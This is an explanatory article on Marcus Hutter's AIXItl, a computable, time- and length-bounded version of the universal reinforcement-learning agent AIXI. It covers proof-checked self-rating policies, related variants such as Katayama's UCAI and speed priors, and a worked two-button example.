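# AIXItl, Hutter's universal agent with bounded time and program length

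## What problem was AIXItl meant to solve?

AIXItl is an algorithm for an artificial agent that learns from rewards. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised it in 2000 as a computable counterpart of AIXI, his mathematical definition of an ideal agent that maximises reward in an environment it initially knows almost nothing about. No computer, however fast or large, can carry out AIXI's definition exactly. AIXItl instead fixes in advance the computation time t that each candidate program gets per round and the maximum length l of those programs.

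Hutter introduced AIXI and AIXItl in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, a 62-page report that calls rewards "credits" and the bounded agent AIξ^tl. He wrote a condensed version that December, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, and published it at the European Conference on Machine Learning in 2001. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) is a fuller exposition, first titled "A Gentle Introduction to The Universal Algorithmic Agent AIXI", and it appeared in the collection *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2005) is the book-length treatment. A later textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), explains the background more gently and adds two decades of further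 results.

### The agent and its environment

The agent and environment interact in cycles numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In cycle k, the agent outputs an action y_k, and the environment returns a percept x_k, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward r_k. The history is all actions and percepts up to that point. A policy p is a program that maps the history to the next action. The environment is also a program, q, which maps the history and the newest action to the next percept.

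Hutter models the agent and its environment, q, as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes) that share two tapes, so each reads what the other writes. Each machine also has a private work tape, so the agent has access to the percepts that q produces but never to q itself.

The agent aims to maximise the sum of rewards from the current cycle k to some last cycle m. The number of cycles in this span, m − k + 1, is the horizon, and it has to be long enough for the task. Hutter's example is a series of chess games in which each move takes one cycle and the only reward is a 1 at the end of a won game. An agent that maximised only the next reward would play terribly, because almost every move brings no immediate reward. With a horizon much longer than a typical game, the same reward leads to good play.

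The problem is hard because the agent does not know q. If it did, it could try every possible behaviour against q and keep the best. There would be only finitely many to try, because Hutter assumes finitely many possible actions and percepts and a finite m.

### The universal mixture and AIXI

Hutter's solution is to consider every environment program at once and give shorter ones more weight. A program q of ℓ(q) bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The agent discards programs that fail to reproduce the history. The weighted sum over all environment programs is the universal mixture, ξ. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for predicting sequences, and ξ extends it to agents. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, since each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

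The value of a policy p in cycle k is then

V(p) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · (r_k + … + r_m)

where the sum runs over the programs q that reproduce the history so far, and r_k to r_m are the rewards that p would collect from q in cycles k to m.

For example, suppose a box has two buttons, A and B, and only three environment programs exist. The first is 2 bits long and returns reward 1 for every press of A. The second is 3 bits long and returns 1 for every press of B. The third is 5 bits long and returns 3 for every press of A from the second cycle on. Each program returns 0 for all other presses. In cycle 1 the agent presses A and receives 0. The 2-bit program would have returned 1, so the agent rules it out. The other two are still possible, with weights 1/8 and 1/32, and two cycles remain.

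| Policy for cycles 2 and 3 | Reward from the 3-bit program | Reward from the 5-bit program | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press A twice | 0 | 6 | 6/32 |
| Press B twice | 2 | 0 | 8/32 |
| Press A, switch to B if A earned 0 | 1 | 6 | 10/32 |
| Press B, switch to A if B earned 0 | 2 | 3 | 11/32 |

The last policy is optimal. The longer program gives three times the reward but has only a quarter of the weight, so it is better to press B first. The policy also uses what the first press reveals. It needs no separate exploration rule, because V already includes the later rewards that this information makes possible.

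AIXI does the same with all environment programs in place of three. In every cycle it takes the action that begins the policy of highest V:

y_k = the next action of argmax_p V(p)

where argmax_p V(p) means the policy p at which V is greatest. The environment returns a percept, the history grows by one cycle, and the calculation starts again.

The main evidence for treating this weighting as an ideal is a convergence result. For any environment with computable probabilities, Hutter bounds the expected squared difference between the predictions of ξ and the true probabilities, summed over all cycles. The total is less than ln 2 times the length of the shortest program for those probabilities, plus a constant. Because the total is finite over infinitely many cycles, the differences must tend towards zero. But this guarantee covers only the history that occurs, while AIXI's choice also depends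 on predictions about actions it never takes. Hutter therefore said he expected AIXI to be universally optimal and gave supporting arguments, but he did not present this as a theorem.

AIXI is supposed to learn from few cycles, but its definition also ignores how long the calculation takes. Hutter illustrates the difference with RSA encryption, where the public key is the product of two large primes. AIXI needs little information to learn the rule "factor the key, then decrypt" because the rule is very short, but factoring a large key takes an enormous amount of computation. Treating efficient learning separately from efficient computation made the theory simple, and AIXItl was Hutter's attempt to bring computation time back in.

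### Why no computer can run AIXI

The real sum V has infinitely many terms, and some of the programs in it never produce an output. A given program may run for a billion steps and then print exactly the history that the agent has seen, or it may loop forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide which. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each contribution as it comes in. The running total never falls, and it approaches V, but no one can ever compute how much is still missing.

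Functions of this kind are called lower semicomputable, or "enumerable" in Hutter's terminology. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a function f as lower semicomputable if some computable function φ(x, n) never decreases as n grows and converges to f(x). The value of any fixed computable policy fits this definition. So does the highest value over all policies, because the maximum of several totals that never decrease also never decreases.

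The missing remainder can matter a great deal for the choice of action. Suppose that in the toy case the 5-bit program is fast and the 3-bit program slow. While only the 5-bit program has finished, the best policy that starts with A stands at 6/32 and the best that starts with B at 3/32. Once the 3-bit program finishes as well, the totals are 10/32 and 11/32. An agent that had to act early would have pressed the wrong button, with nothing in the running totals to warn of it. Hutter says of the full theory that the provisional actions eventually settle on AIXI's action but that "we can never be sure" when they have done so, and that the convergence is far too slow to be of direct use. (Even this needs a qualification, which Leike and Hutter (2015) supplied in *On the Computability of AIXI*: two actions may have exactly equal value, and detecting such a tie is harder than approximating the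 values.)

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable, whichever universal Turing machine defines the weights. Suppose some program did compute AIXI's actions. An environment program could then run it as a subroutine, returning reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would and reward 1 in every cycle after the first departure. As ξ's predictions for the actions AIXI actually takes in that environment become accurate, the expected reward for continuing to act the same way falls towards 0. But the environment program has a fixed positive weight in ξ, so the expected reward for departing never falls below that weight, and eventually departing has the higher value. AIXI by definition takes the action with the highest value, so it would have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

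That leaves approximation from below, which works only under two conditions. The first is that no reward is negative. If a slow program reproduced the history and then returned a large negative reward for pressing B, it would lower the total for B when it finished, so the earlier total would not have been a lower bound. Hutter therefore restricts rewards to the range from 0 to some maximum, and notes that AIXItl in particular needs this. Adding a constant to every reward can remove the negative ones. According to Leike and Hutter, this leaves the best policies unchanged if the probabilities of the possible next percepts always add up to 1. Under ξ, however, they add up to less, because some programs print the history and then stop producing output. The added constant makes every further cycle worth more, so it can change the ranking between a policy that risks the output stopping and one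 that does not.

The other condition concerns normalisation. Dividing V by the total weight of the surviving programs gives an expected reward in the ordinary sense. In the toy case this weight is 5/32, and the best policy has an expected reward of 11/5, or 2.2. The divisor is the same for every policy, so omitting it does not change which policy wins. Hutter omits it because it too is approximated gradually from below, and a quotient of two rising numbers can rise or fall. For example, when only the 3-bit program has finished, the policy of pressing B twice has a normalised value of 8/32 divided by 4/32, which is 2. When the 5-bit program finishes, the value drops to 8/5, or 1.6.

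More recent work supports both conditions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) derives lower semicomputable values for non-negative rewards that include 0. It also notes that Bayesian updating, which involves a division of the same sort, often destroys lower semicomputability. The conditions matter because they let a long enough finite computation confirm that a number lies below V, if it does. No finite computation can confirm in the same way that a number lies above V. AIXItl relies on this asymmetry.

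### What Hutter set out to build

Research on artificial intelligence assumes that some program, running on a sufficiently powerful computer, can behave intelligently. Suppose such a program exists, is l bits long, and needs at most t computation steps per cycle. Hutter asked whether one can write down an explicit algorithm that does at least as well, even though nobody knows what that program looks like.

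The best conceivable result would be an agent that needs only t steps per cycle and is at least as intelligent as every other program with that time limit. Hutter remarks that this would be the final goal of the field, but he doubts that it can be achieved, by analogy with prediction. A universal predictor for a class gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any other predictor in the class gives it. ξ does this for the computable predictors, but ξ is not computable, and no computable predictor can do the same. Given any computable candidate, one can write a program that always outputs whichever next bit the candidate gives the lower probability. After n bits, the candidate has given the program's output a probability of at most 2^(−n), while a predictor that runs the program gives it probability 1, so the ratio between the two falls below any fixed fraction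 as n grows.

It is less clear how far the analogy applies to agents with a time limit. The program that defeats the candidate has to run the candidate first and then do a little more, so it needs slightly more time and may exceed the limit. Hutter offers no proof and says only that an equally fast agent may not exist.

Hutter settled for an agent that needs c · t steps per cycle, for some constant c. There are roughly 2^l programs of up to l bits, and the unknown intelligent one is among them. The agent runs them all for t steps in every cycle and uses the best output, so c is about 2^l. This factor is enormous for any program of interesting length, but it doesn't grow with the number of cycles. Hutter compares the scheme to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare.

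The good outputs still have to be picked out from the rest, and Hutter has identified this selection as the difficult part since the first report. The natural measure for comparing outputs is V, which no program can compute, and the selection must also finish within a limited time.

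## Why not just put a time limit on the models of the world?

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to keep only the environment programs of at most l bits that need at most t steps, and to plan with those exactly as AIXI would. Hutter first worked out this idea, then gave it up for the one that became AIXItl.

### The time-limited mixture

The limited version of ξ is

ξ_tl(percepts given actions) = Σ_ρ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)) · ρ(percepts given actions)

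where the sum runs over all programs ρ with length ℓ(ρ) ≤ l and running time ≤ t. Each ρ computes a probability for a sequence of percepts instead of producing one definite sequence. The unlimited mixture doesn't need such programs, but a limited one does. A deterministic program that reproduces 1,000 coin tosses has to contain them in some form, so it will usually be about 1,000 bits long. A history with many more than l bits of noise would therefore rule out nearly every deterministic program of l bits or less.

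As l and t grow, ξ_tl approaches ξ. If the true environment is within the limits, ξ_tl gives every history at least a fixed fraction of its true probability, just as ξ does for any computable environment. Hutter therefore expected an agent that plans with ξ_tl to outperform any agent that plans with only one of the bounded programs.

How much this covers depends on the problem. Hutter says the environment is often easy to compute in problems such as classification and finding the minimum of a function. Strategic games are harder because the environment includes the opponent, and a program may need a lot of time to predict a strong one. Hutter also counts the chemistry of biological molecules as a hard case.

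### What exhaustive planning costs

Write |Y| for the number of possible actions, |X| for the number of possible percepts and h for the horizon. One cycle can go |Y| · |X| ways, so h cycles can go |Y|^h · |X|^h ways. The agent needs the probability of each of these continuations. To get one such probability it runs about 2^l programs for up to t steps each. It then works backwards from the last cycle, averaging over percepts and taking the best action at each point. Up to a constant factor, the cost per cycle is

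|Y|^h · |X|^h · 2^l · t

Suppose a box has two buttons and four possible percepts, and the agent plans with a horizon of 10 cycles. There are then 8^10 possible continuations, or about a billion. Running about a million programs of up to 20 bits for 1,000 steps each on every continuation takes around 10^18 steps. A machine that does a billion steps a second would need 36 years to choose each button press. Extending the horizon by one cycle multiplies this time by eight.

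An agent that already knew the environment program and planned in the same exhaustive way would need |Y|^h · |X|^h · t steps, or about 18 minutes in the example. So not knowing the environment multiplies the number of steps by 2^l, the kind of constant factor that Hutter was prepared to accept.

The problem is that the result compares the universal agent with a weak one. In chess, the universal agent with time 2^l · t is superior to any brute-force minimax player with time t. A minimax player picks the move with the best outcome against the opponent's strongest replies. Hutter concludes that the universal agent would be practically useless even if the factor 2^l did not matter, because a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time plays very poorly.

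In chess, each side has about 30 legal moves, so a move and its reply can go 900 ways, and three moves with their replies can go about 700 million ways. A planner that can examine a billion continuations per turn therefore sees three moves ahead. If the only reward is a 1 for a won game, it has no reason to prefer one move to another until a win is within three moves. Real chess programs skip unpromising lines, estimate how good an unfinished position is, and reuse earlier analysis. But such a program is a policy, which chooses moves and doesn't determine the opponent's replies. It therefore can't be part of a mixture of environment programs, and the result doesn't compare the universal agent with it.

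Planning takes almost no computation when the agent only has to predict the next bit of a sequence, because then h is 1 and there are two actions and two percepts. In that case the time-limited agent competes with every prediction program of up to l bits and t/2 steps, provided the program restarts its calculation in each cycle. Hutter considered this condition too restrictive for AI in general, because he thought that probably no AI system of practical interest discards its intermediate results after every cycle.

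### What AIXItl limits instead

AIXItl instead applies the limits t and l to the policies, and a third number, l_P, limits the length of proofs. Environment programs have no limit. The value V of a candidate is still its value under the full mixture ξ, which includes environment programs longer than l bits or slower than t steps. AIXItl uses each candidate's own estimates of V rather than computing V itself, and it admits only candidates with a proof that their estimates are never too high.

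This answers the chess objection. A clever chess program that fits the limits can be one of the candidates, if it comes with a suitable estimate and proof, and it may store its analysis from one move to the next. The opponent may take far longer than t to compute a move. The factor |Y|^h · |X|^h also disappears from the computation time, because AIXItl doesn't do any planning of its own. Each candidate plans however its program specifies, if at all.

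AIXItl also chooses actions differently from the time-limited mixture. In the mixture, all surviving models contribute to the choice in proportion to their weights, which Hutter compares to a weighted majority vote. AIXItl follows only the candidate with the highest estimate in each cycle. Sunehag (2026) distinguishes the two ideas in *From Grind to Grasp*, noting that Hutter considers length and time bounds both on models of the environment and on the agent's policies.

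Short descriptions of AIXItl often mix up the two agents, or describe the rejected agent as AIXItl. In an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes AIXItl as a version of AIXI that considers only hypotheses of limited length and running time. He adds that it needs only "an unphysically large finite computer", which is true of both agents. The 2022 survey *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* also describes AIXItl as considering only environment models of limited length, but gives its computation time as t · 2^l.

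That combination is wrong for either agent. In the example with two buttons, t · 2^l is about a billion steps, or one second. AIXItl's work per cycle is of this order, not counting the proof checking, which is done only once. The agent that the survey describes would need 36 years if it planned by brute force.

The survey also objects that simulating a person's surroundings would require such a large l that 2^l becomes impossibly large. But AIXItl only needs l to be as large as the length of a good policy, and a program that gets around a city competently could be much shorter than one that simulates the city. I don't think this answers the objection, because 2^l is impossibly large for either program.

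The mistaken description also hides a possible weakness of the real agent. *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, a post on an online forum, describes a simple game. In each round the agent sees a 512-bit string and presses 0 or 1. It then sees a 256-bit string that a standard hash function, SHA-512, turns into the first string. Pressing 1 always earns a dollar. The function is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse, so when the agent has to act, it cannot prove that any string hashes to the one it was shown. According to the post, it therefore cannot prove that the natural model of the game fits the current round, so it has to use models that treat this round as special and may never learn to press 1.

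The argument is informal, but an agent with the time-limited mixture wouldn't face the difficulty. Its models include a short, fast program that treats both strings as random noise and pays a dollar for pressing 1. That program predicts every reward correctly, so its share of the weight should grow until the agent presses 1. The problem comes from AIXItl's proof requirement, so anyone who mistakes AIXItl for this agent will miss it.

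### Katayama's alternative

Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, also limits the models of the world, but without capping their running time or length. The environment programs of his agent, UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI), are written in a language in which every program finishes. One such language is a typed lambda calculus, a notation for functions whose typing rules exclude endless loops.

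An environment has to return a percept in every cycle anyway, so Katayama thinks this restriction loses little. A world can still contain a computer that runs forever, as long as each cycle covers only a finite part of the run. But any language of this kind leaves out some computable functions that always finish.

With a time limit, the agent can tell how far its running total is from the true value, which is impossible with ξ. It can run every program up to some length to the end, then bound the total weight of the longer ones. Suppose the running total for pressing A is then 0.01 higher than for pressing B, and the longer programs can add at most 0.002 to either value. A is the better action, and the agent can ignore the longer programs.

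Katayama proves that the value of each action is computable to any desired precision. The proof uses exact real arithmetic, which represents a number as an endless stream of digits and computes each digit only when it is needed. Katayama allows −1 as a digit besides 0 and 1, so the program can output a 1 early and correct it with a −1 later. With only 0 and 1, the program might never be able to output the first digit of some sums. For example, adding 0.010101… and 0.001010… gives 0.011111… for as long as the pattern continues, but a later carry could still change the first digit after the point.

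Negative rewards are not a problem here either. Every program in UCAI returns a percept in every cycle, so adding a constant to all rewards raises the value of every action by the same amount.

Ties remain a problem. If two actions have exactly the same value, a program that compares them digit by digit never finds a difference and never stops. Katayama points out that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also has to pick the largest of several real numbers, and that programmers simply stop at some precision. To get an exact result instead, he changes the weight of each program q from 2^(−ℓ(q)) to

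2^(−ℓ(q)) · (1 − δ · d(q))

where d(q) is a random number between 0 and 1 with endlessly many digits, and δ is tiny, for example 2^(−64). Accidental ties then have probability zero. Katayama proves that the agent's choice of action is computable with probability 1, given an ideal source of random bits and a language with an if–then construct.

UCAI covers more environments than the time-limited mixture, because a typed lambda calculus can simulate a Turing machine with any given timeout and UCAI has no length limit. In that sense it is "more powerful than AIXItl", as the paper's title puts it. Katayama makes the same comparison, since he describes AIXItl as an agent with 2^l candidate environment programs, each with its own timeout.

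His theorems don't establish the claim against Hutter's actual agent. The mixture ξ, which is the standard for judging AIXItl's candidates, includes environment programs that no language whose programs all terminate can express. AIXItl also has a fixed limit on computation per cycle, whereas nobody can predict how many digits UCAI will need to tell the values of two actions apart. But UCAI finds the best action for its own mixture, and AIXItl has no comparable guarantee, so neither agent is simply stronger than the other. A version of UCAI with a deadline could serve as one of AIXItl's candidate policies, if it fits the limits and a short enough proof shows that its estimates never exceed V.

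Katayama concedes that UCAI must simulate the environment many times in every cycle. He expects it to make better use of a deadline than the time-limited mixture, because it can skip long programs once shorter ones have determined which action to choose. If the deadline comes first, it can choose at random among the actions still tied on the digits computed so far. But he gives no bound on the running time, and *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* reasonably objects that the number of programs still grows exponentially with their length.

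### Penalising slow programs

A speed prior lowers the weight of slow programs gradually instead of cutting them off. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a variant that gives a sequence x the weight

S(x) = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

where the sum runs over the programs p that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to do so. Doubling the running time costs as much weight as one extra bit of length. A 25-bit program that needs 10 steps therefore gets about three times the weight of a 20-bit program that needs 1,000.

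Predictions with this prior are good if the true source is efficient to compute. For a deterministic sequence that some program generates in polynomial time, Filan and colleagues prove that the number of errors grows only logarithmically with the length of the sequence. Unlike ξ, the prior is computable, but their general method for computing it takes doubly exponential time, and they prove that no polynomial-time method exists. These results are about prediction, and an agent that planned by brute force with a speed prior would still have to go through |Y|^h · |X|^h continuations in every cycle.

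## How does AIXItl choose an action?

AIXItl's candidate programs do the planning, so in each cycle AIXItl only has to pick one of them to follow. This choice is difficult because an algorithm has to make it. A person who picked a good program from the 2^l candidates would be adding their own intelligence to the agent, which Hutter calls cheating in the lecture slides for *Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

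### Programs that rate themselves

AIXItl can't compare the programs by V, because V is incomputable. Hutter notes that approximating V by brute force has much the same structure as AIXI's own choice of action and also takes too long. According to Hutter's December 2000 short version of the theory, a computable substitute for ξ would give only a crude estimate in the time available. He also wanted a measure that approaches V as the limits t and l grow, since otherwise AIXItl would not approach AIXI.

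Hutter has the candidate programs do the estimating as well. In cycle k, each program has t steps to print both an action y_k and its claimed value w_k, which is an estimate of its own V. AIXItl then only has to find the largest w_k.

An estimate of this kind can take much less computation than a general method for computing V, because it can rely on how the particular program works. A program that always presses button A needs to estimate only the reward from pressing A and can ignore every other policy. Hutter compares the procedure with one aspect of human thinking, in which a person considers several possible reactions, estimates the consequences of each as well as time allows, and picks the best.

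### Taking over in the middle

AIXItl may follow one program in cycle 1 and a different one in cycle 2. The second program then has a history containing an action it would not have chosen.

This causes no trouble in the definition of AIXI. For every policy that disagrees with the history, another policy agrees with it and acts identically from now on, so Hutter could consider only the policies that agree. This doesn't work with a length limit, because the replacement policy may need the past actions written into it, which could make it too long. After a million choices between two buttons, recording them could take up to a million extra bits. Dropping every program that disagrees with the history would be too restrictive, since a program that chose a different action in cycle 1 may be the best one in cycle 50.

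In each cycle, every candidate program outputs a claimed value and a proposed action, then reads the action AIXItl actually took, which may be different, and then the percept. The program's actual value V in cycle k is the ξ-weighted reward it would collect if it took control in that cycle and kept it until the last cycle of the horizon. Earlier cycles affect V only by providing evidence about the environment and by setting the position from which the program has to continue.

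That position can be bad. Hutter points out that continuing another player's chess game is usually very difficult. A strong chess program may therefore have a low value halfway through a game that another program has been playing, and be selected only when the next game starts. Hutter expects this to cause little trouble in environments made up of independent episodes.

The candidates also keep their working memory between cycles. This saves time, and the fixed limit t makes it necessary. By cycle k the history is at least k symbols long, so a program that reread it from the beginning would need at least k steps. After t cycles, it would run out of time before it finished. AIXItl instead adds the newest action and percept to each program's input and lets the program continue from where it stopped. It does this for all the candidates, including those it has never followed, so their memories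 are up to date if it follows one of them later.

### Valid approximations

AIXItl can't choose well between programs using their claimed values alone. A very short program could press A and output a claimed value of one million in every cycle, and it would win every time.

AIXItl could not detect an overstated claim by observing the rewards that follow. The claim is about an average over all environment programs, so no single series of rewards contradicts it. Computing more of V doesn't help either, since a finite computation can confirm that a number lies below V but not that it lies above. A good record would not be enough, because a program could make modest claims for a thousand cycles and an enormous one in the next.

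Hutter therefore demands that no program ever overrates itself. He calls a program that meets this condition a valid approximation and defines it by the formula

VA(p) ≡ ∀k ∀h : p(h) = w_1 y_1 … w_k y_k ⇒ w_k ≤ V(p, h)

Here h is a history of the actions and percepts of cycles 1 to k − 1, and V(p, h) is the value of p if it takes over after h. In words, the claim w_k that the program outputs with its action y_k is no greater than the program's true value at that point, for every cycle k and every possible history.

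The condition must hold even for histories that never occur, because AIXItl decides which programs to admit before the first cycle. It rules out only overestimates of future reward, since these could put a terrible program in control, whereas an underestimate can only keep a program from being followed. A program that always estimates 0 therefore satisfies the condition, because rewards are never negative.

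The value in the formula is the average under ξ, so a program can claim a high value, satisfy VA(p), and then receive no reward from the real environment. Claims from different cycles are also not comparable. V is not divided by the total weight of the environment programs that still fit the history, so it tends to shrink as the history rules more of them out. AIXItl only compares claims made in the same cycle.

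AIXItl requires a proof of VA(p) that is at most l_P bits long, because neither observation nor computation can establish VA(p) for all histories. It ignores any program that satisfies VA(p) but has no proof that short.

### The nine steps

Hutter gives the algorithm, which he calls p*, in nine steps:

1. Write out every binary string of length l_P and read each one as a proof in a fixed formal system. Whenever a string proves VA(p) for some program p, keep p.
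2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If the program prints a claim and an action within t steps in a cycle, change nothing. Otherwise stop it and enter w_k = 0 with an arbitrary action.
4. Start the first cycle, k = 1.
5. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far, each continuing its computation from the previous cycle. Send their outputs to an auxiliary tape, which the environment does not read.
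6. Select the program with the highest claim w_k.
7. Output that program's action as y_k.
8. Read the percept x_k from the environment.
9. Increase k by 1 and go back to step 5.

AIXItl carries out the first three steps only once, so the set of candidates never changes. It does not update a model of the environment. Any learning happens inside the candidates, whose actions and claims change as the history grows.

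Step 1 uses strings of exactly l_P bits. Hutter means to include shorter proofs too, so they must be padded, for example by repeating an axiom at the start. A proof of VA(p) has to contain the text of p, so l_P must be larger than l, and Hutter expects it to be much larger. Without step 2, the list could therefore include programs far longer than l, and AIXItl would have to run them all in every cycle.

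The timer in step 3 leaves a gap in the guarantee, because the proof from step 1 is about the program without a timer. Entering a claim of 0 is safe in the cycle where the program runs out of time, but an earlier claim may depend on what the program does in that cycle. Suppose a program claims a high value in cycle 1 because it will factor a large number in cycle 2 and collect a reward for the answer. The claim can be true and have a proof, since VA(p) places no condition on running time. But if the factoring takes more than t steps, the timer stops the program in cycle 2 and it never collects the reward. Hutter's steps do not exclude such a program. Requiring a proof about the program together with its timer could close the gap, though that proof might be longer. Hutter also doesn't specify how a program resumes after the timer has stopped it.

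### Checking a proof

A formal system consists of a notation for statements, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Hutter says only that the system must be able to describe Turing machines and provability. For details, he refers to a related construction in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002). That construction requires that a machine can list all correct proofs and that the system has expressions for a program's output on a given input and for its running time. AIXItl doesn't need the expression for running time, because it enforces the limit t by counting steps.

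VA(p) contains V, which no program can compute, but the system can still define V as the limit of its running totals. The statement "w ≤ V" then means that for every ε > 0, some running total is greater than w − ε. A proof can establish this without computing V, just as one can prove that an infinite sum is at least 1 without adding up all its terms.

To check a string, AIXItl splits it into formulas and goes through them in order. Each formula has to be an axiom or follow from earlier formulas. For a suitable set of axioms, Hutter says, the only rule of inference needed is modus ponens, which derives G from the two formulas F and F → G. Let Idle be a program that always claims 0. The end of a proof about it might look like this:

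- Idle claims 0 after every history.
- If Idle claims 0 after every history, then VA(Idle).
- VA(Idle).

To verify the last line, the checker looks for an earlier line of the form "if F, then VA(Idle)" and finds the second line. It then looks for F by itself and finds it in the first line. In a complete proof, those two lines would follow from axioms about how programs run and from the fact that rewards are never negative. Since the last line, VA(Idle), has the form VA(p), AIXItl keeps the program Idle.

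Checking one formula in an n-bit proof takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n. The proof contains at most about n formulas, so checking all of it takes on the order of n² steps. AIXItl needs no skill at finding proofs because it tries every string, nearly all of which are nonsense.

The axioms must be true. Contradictory axioms imply every statement, including VA(p) for the program that always outputs one million as its estimated value.

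### A run of two cycles

The box with buttons A and B can serve as an example again, with cycle 3 as the last cycle. Its 2-bit program has weight 1/4 and pays 1 for A, its 3-bit program has weight 1/8 and pays 1 for B, and its 5-bit program has weight 1/32 and pays 3 for A from cycle 2 on. Suppose there are five candidates, each no longer than l bits:

- **Boast** presses B and claims 100 in every cycle.
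- **Planner** works out the best policy and its exact value, which takes more than t steps.
- **Always-A** presses A. It claims 1/4 for each cycle that remains, counting the current one, as long as the history fits the 2-bit program. If the history doesn't fit, it claims 0.
- **Always-B** presses B. It claims 1/8 for each remaining cycle as long as the history fits the 3-bit program, and otherwise 0.
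- **Switch** starts with A. It then repeats the last press if that earned a reward and changes buttons if it earned nothing. Its claim covers the current cycle only. It claims 1/4 when it presses A and the 2-bit program fits the history, 1/8 when it presses B and the 3-bit program fits, and otherwise 0.

Boast fails at step 1. No policy in this box has a value near 100, so VA(Boast) is false and has no proof. VA can be proved for the other four. For example, Always-A's claimed value is exactly what the 2-bit program contributes to its actual value, and the other environment programs can only add to that. The same argument would work for the full mixture ξ, because adding environment programs never lowers V.

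The table gives each program's claimed value alongside its true value, which AIXItl never computes. Between the two cycles, AIXItl presses A and receives a reward of 0.

| Program | Cycle 1: action | Claim | V | Cycle 2: action | Claim | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-A | A | 24/32 | 30/32 | A | 0 | 6/32 |
| Always-B | B | 12/32 | 12/32 | B | 8/32 | 8/32 |
| Switch | A | 8/32 | 35/32 | B | 4/32 | 11/32 |
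| Planner | arbitrary | 0 (stopped) | – | arbitrary | 0 (stopped) | – |

In cycle 1, Always-A has the highest claim, so AIXItl presses A. The reward is 0, which rules out the 2-bit program. Always-A's whole claim depended on that program, so its claim drops to 0 in cycle 2. Always-B had proposed B in cycle 1, but it reads the real history, in which pressing A earned 0. That history fits the 3-bit program, so Always-B claims 8/32 for the two cycles left, and AIXItl presses B. If the 3-bit program is the real environment, pressing B earns a reward of 1.

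AIXItl never follows Switch, although Switch has the highest true value in both cycles. Its value of 35/32 in cycle 1 is the most any policy can achieve in this box. But Switch counts only one cycle's reward in its claims, so it loses to programs with worse policies but better estimates. The same policy with a more complete estimate could claim up to 35/32 and win at once. In this run AIXItl presses the same buttons Switch would have pressed, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this.

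### Claims close to the optimum

Always-A's claims are based on a single environment program. Provable claims can be much higher, and Hutter argues that they can get arbitrarily close to V*, the highest value any policy has after the given history.

V* is lower semicomputable, so a program can approximate it from below. Hutter defines a program p_i that runs this approximation for i steps in each cycle, then prints the total reached so far as its claim, along with the corresponding action. The claim never exceeds V*, and it converges to V* as i grows.

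Suppose again that the 5-bit program is fast and the 3-bit program is slow. After the press of A that earned 0, p_i claims 6/32 and presses A if i is small, but claims 11/32 and presses B if i is larger. Both claims are valid, and if both versions of p_i fit the limits, AIXItl follows the one that claims 11/32. If t is too small for the larger i, the only version AIXItl can follow presses A, which is the wrong button.

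Hutter's short description omits a difficulty here. VA(p_i) requires p_i's claim to be no higher than p_i's own value, so showing that the claim is no higher than V* is not enough. In the next cycle, p_i starts a new search with a longer history. Within i steps, that search may find only a worse plan than before, and if p_i switches to it, p_i's value can end up lower than it claimed. One can fix this by having p_i store the plan behind its claim and switch only to a plan with a higher total. Its value then can't fall below its claim, and the proof works.

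Programs of this kind are short because they consist of a fixed procedure and the number i, which takes only about 20 bits when i is a million. One general argument proves VA(p_i) for every i, so the proofs don't grow much either. The time t does limit the claims, because it has to be at least i.

The i needed for a given accuracy also depends on the history, and no single i is enough for all cycles. Hutter says this does not matter because AIXItl may follow a different program in each cycle. That is right if t can be as large as necessary, but with a fixed t, AIXItl can use p_i only for i up to about t. In some later cycle, even the best of these programs may claim a value far below V*.

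A candidate can also justify a claim using environment programs that are far too slow for it to run, if it has a proof that they are equivalent to faster ones. Hutter points to tasks such as computing the digits of π, which have both short, slow programs and long, fast ones. Suppose an environment program of 100 bits is too slow to run, but a program of 150 bits does the same thing quickly. A candidate that runs only the fast program can count its rewards with weight 2^(−150). If it also has a proof that the two are equivalent, it can count them with weight 2^(−100), which is about 10^15 times as large, and so justify a higher claim.

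### Checking claims during the run

A program can also check its own claims in each cycle. It either searches for a proof that the number it is about to print is no greater than the program's value after the actual history, or calculates the number in a way that makes overstatement impossible, as Always-A does. If it can't guarantee a number in time, it claims 0. A chess program might claim 0 in most positions and claim more only after finding a forced win against the opponents it has modelled.

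AIXItl still needs a proof of VA(p) for such a program before the first cycle. Hutter considers this proof easy because it only has to show that the program never prints a positive claim without a successful check, and it doesn't have to involve chess. He therefore treats cycle-by-cycle checking as a special case of the general scheme. The hard reasoning happens in each cycle instead of the setup phase, so it has to cover only one history but must fit within t steps.

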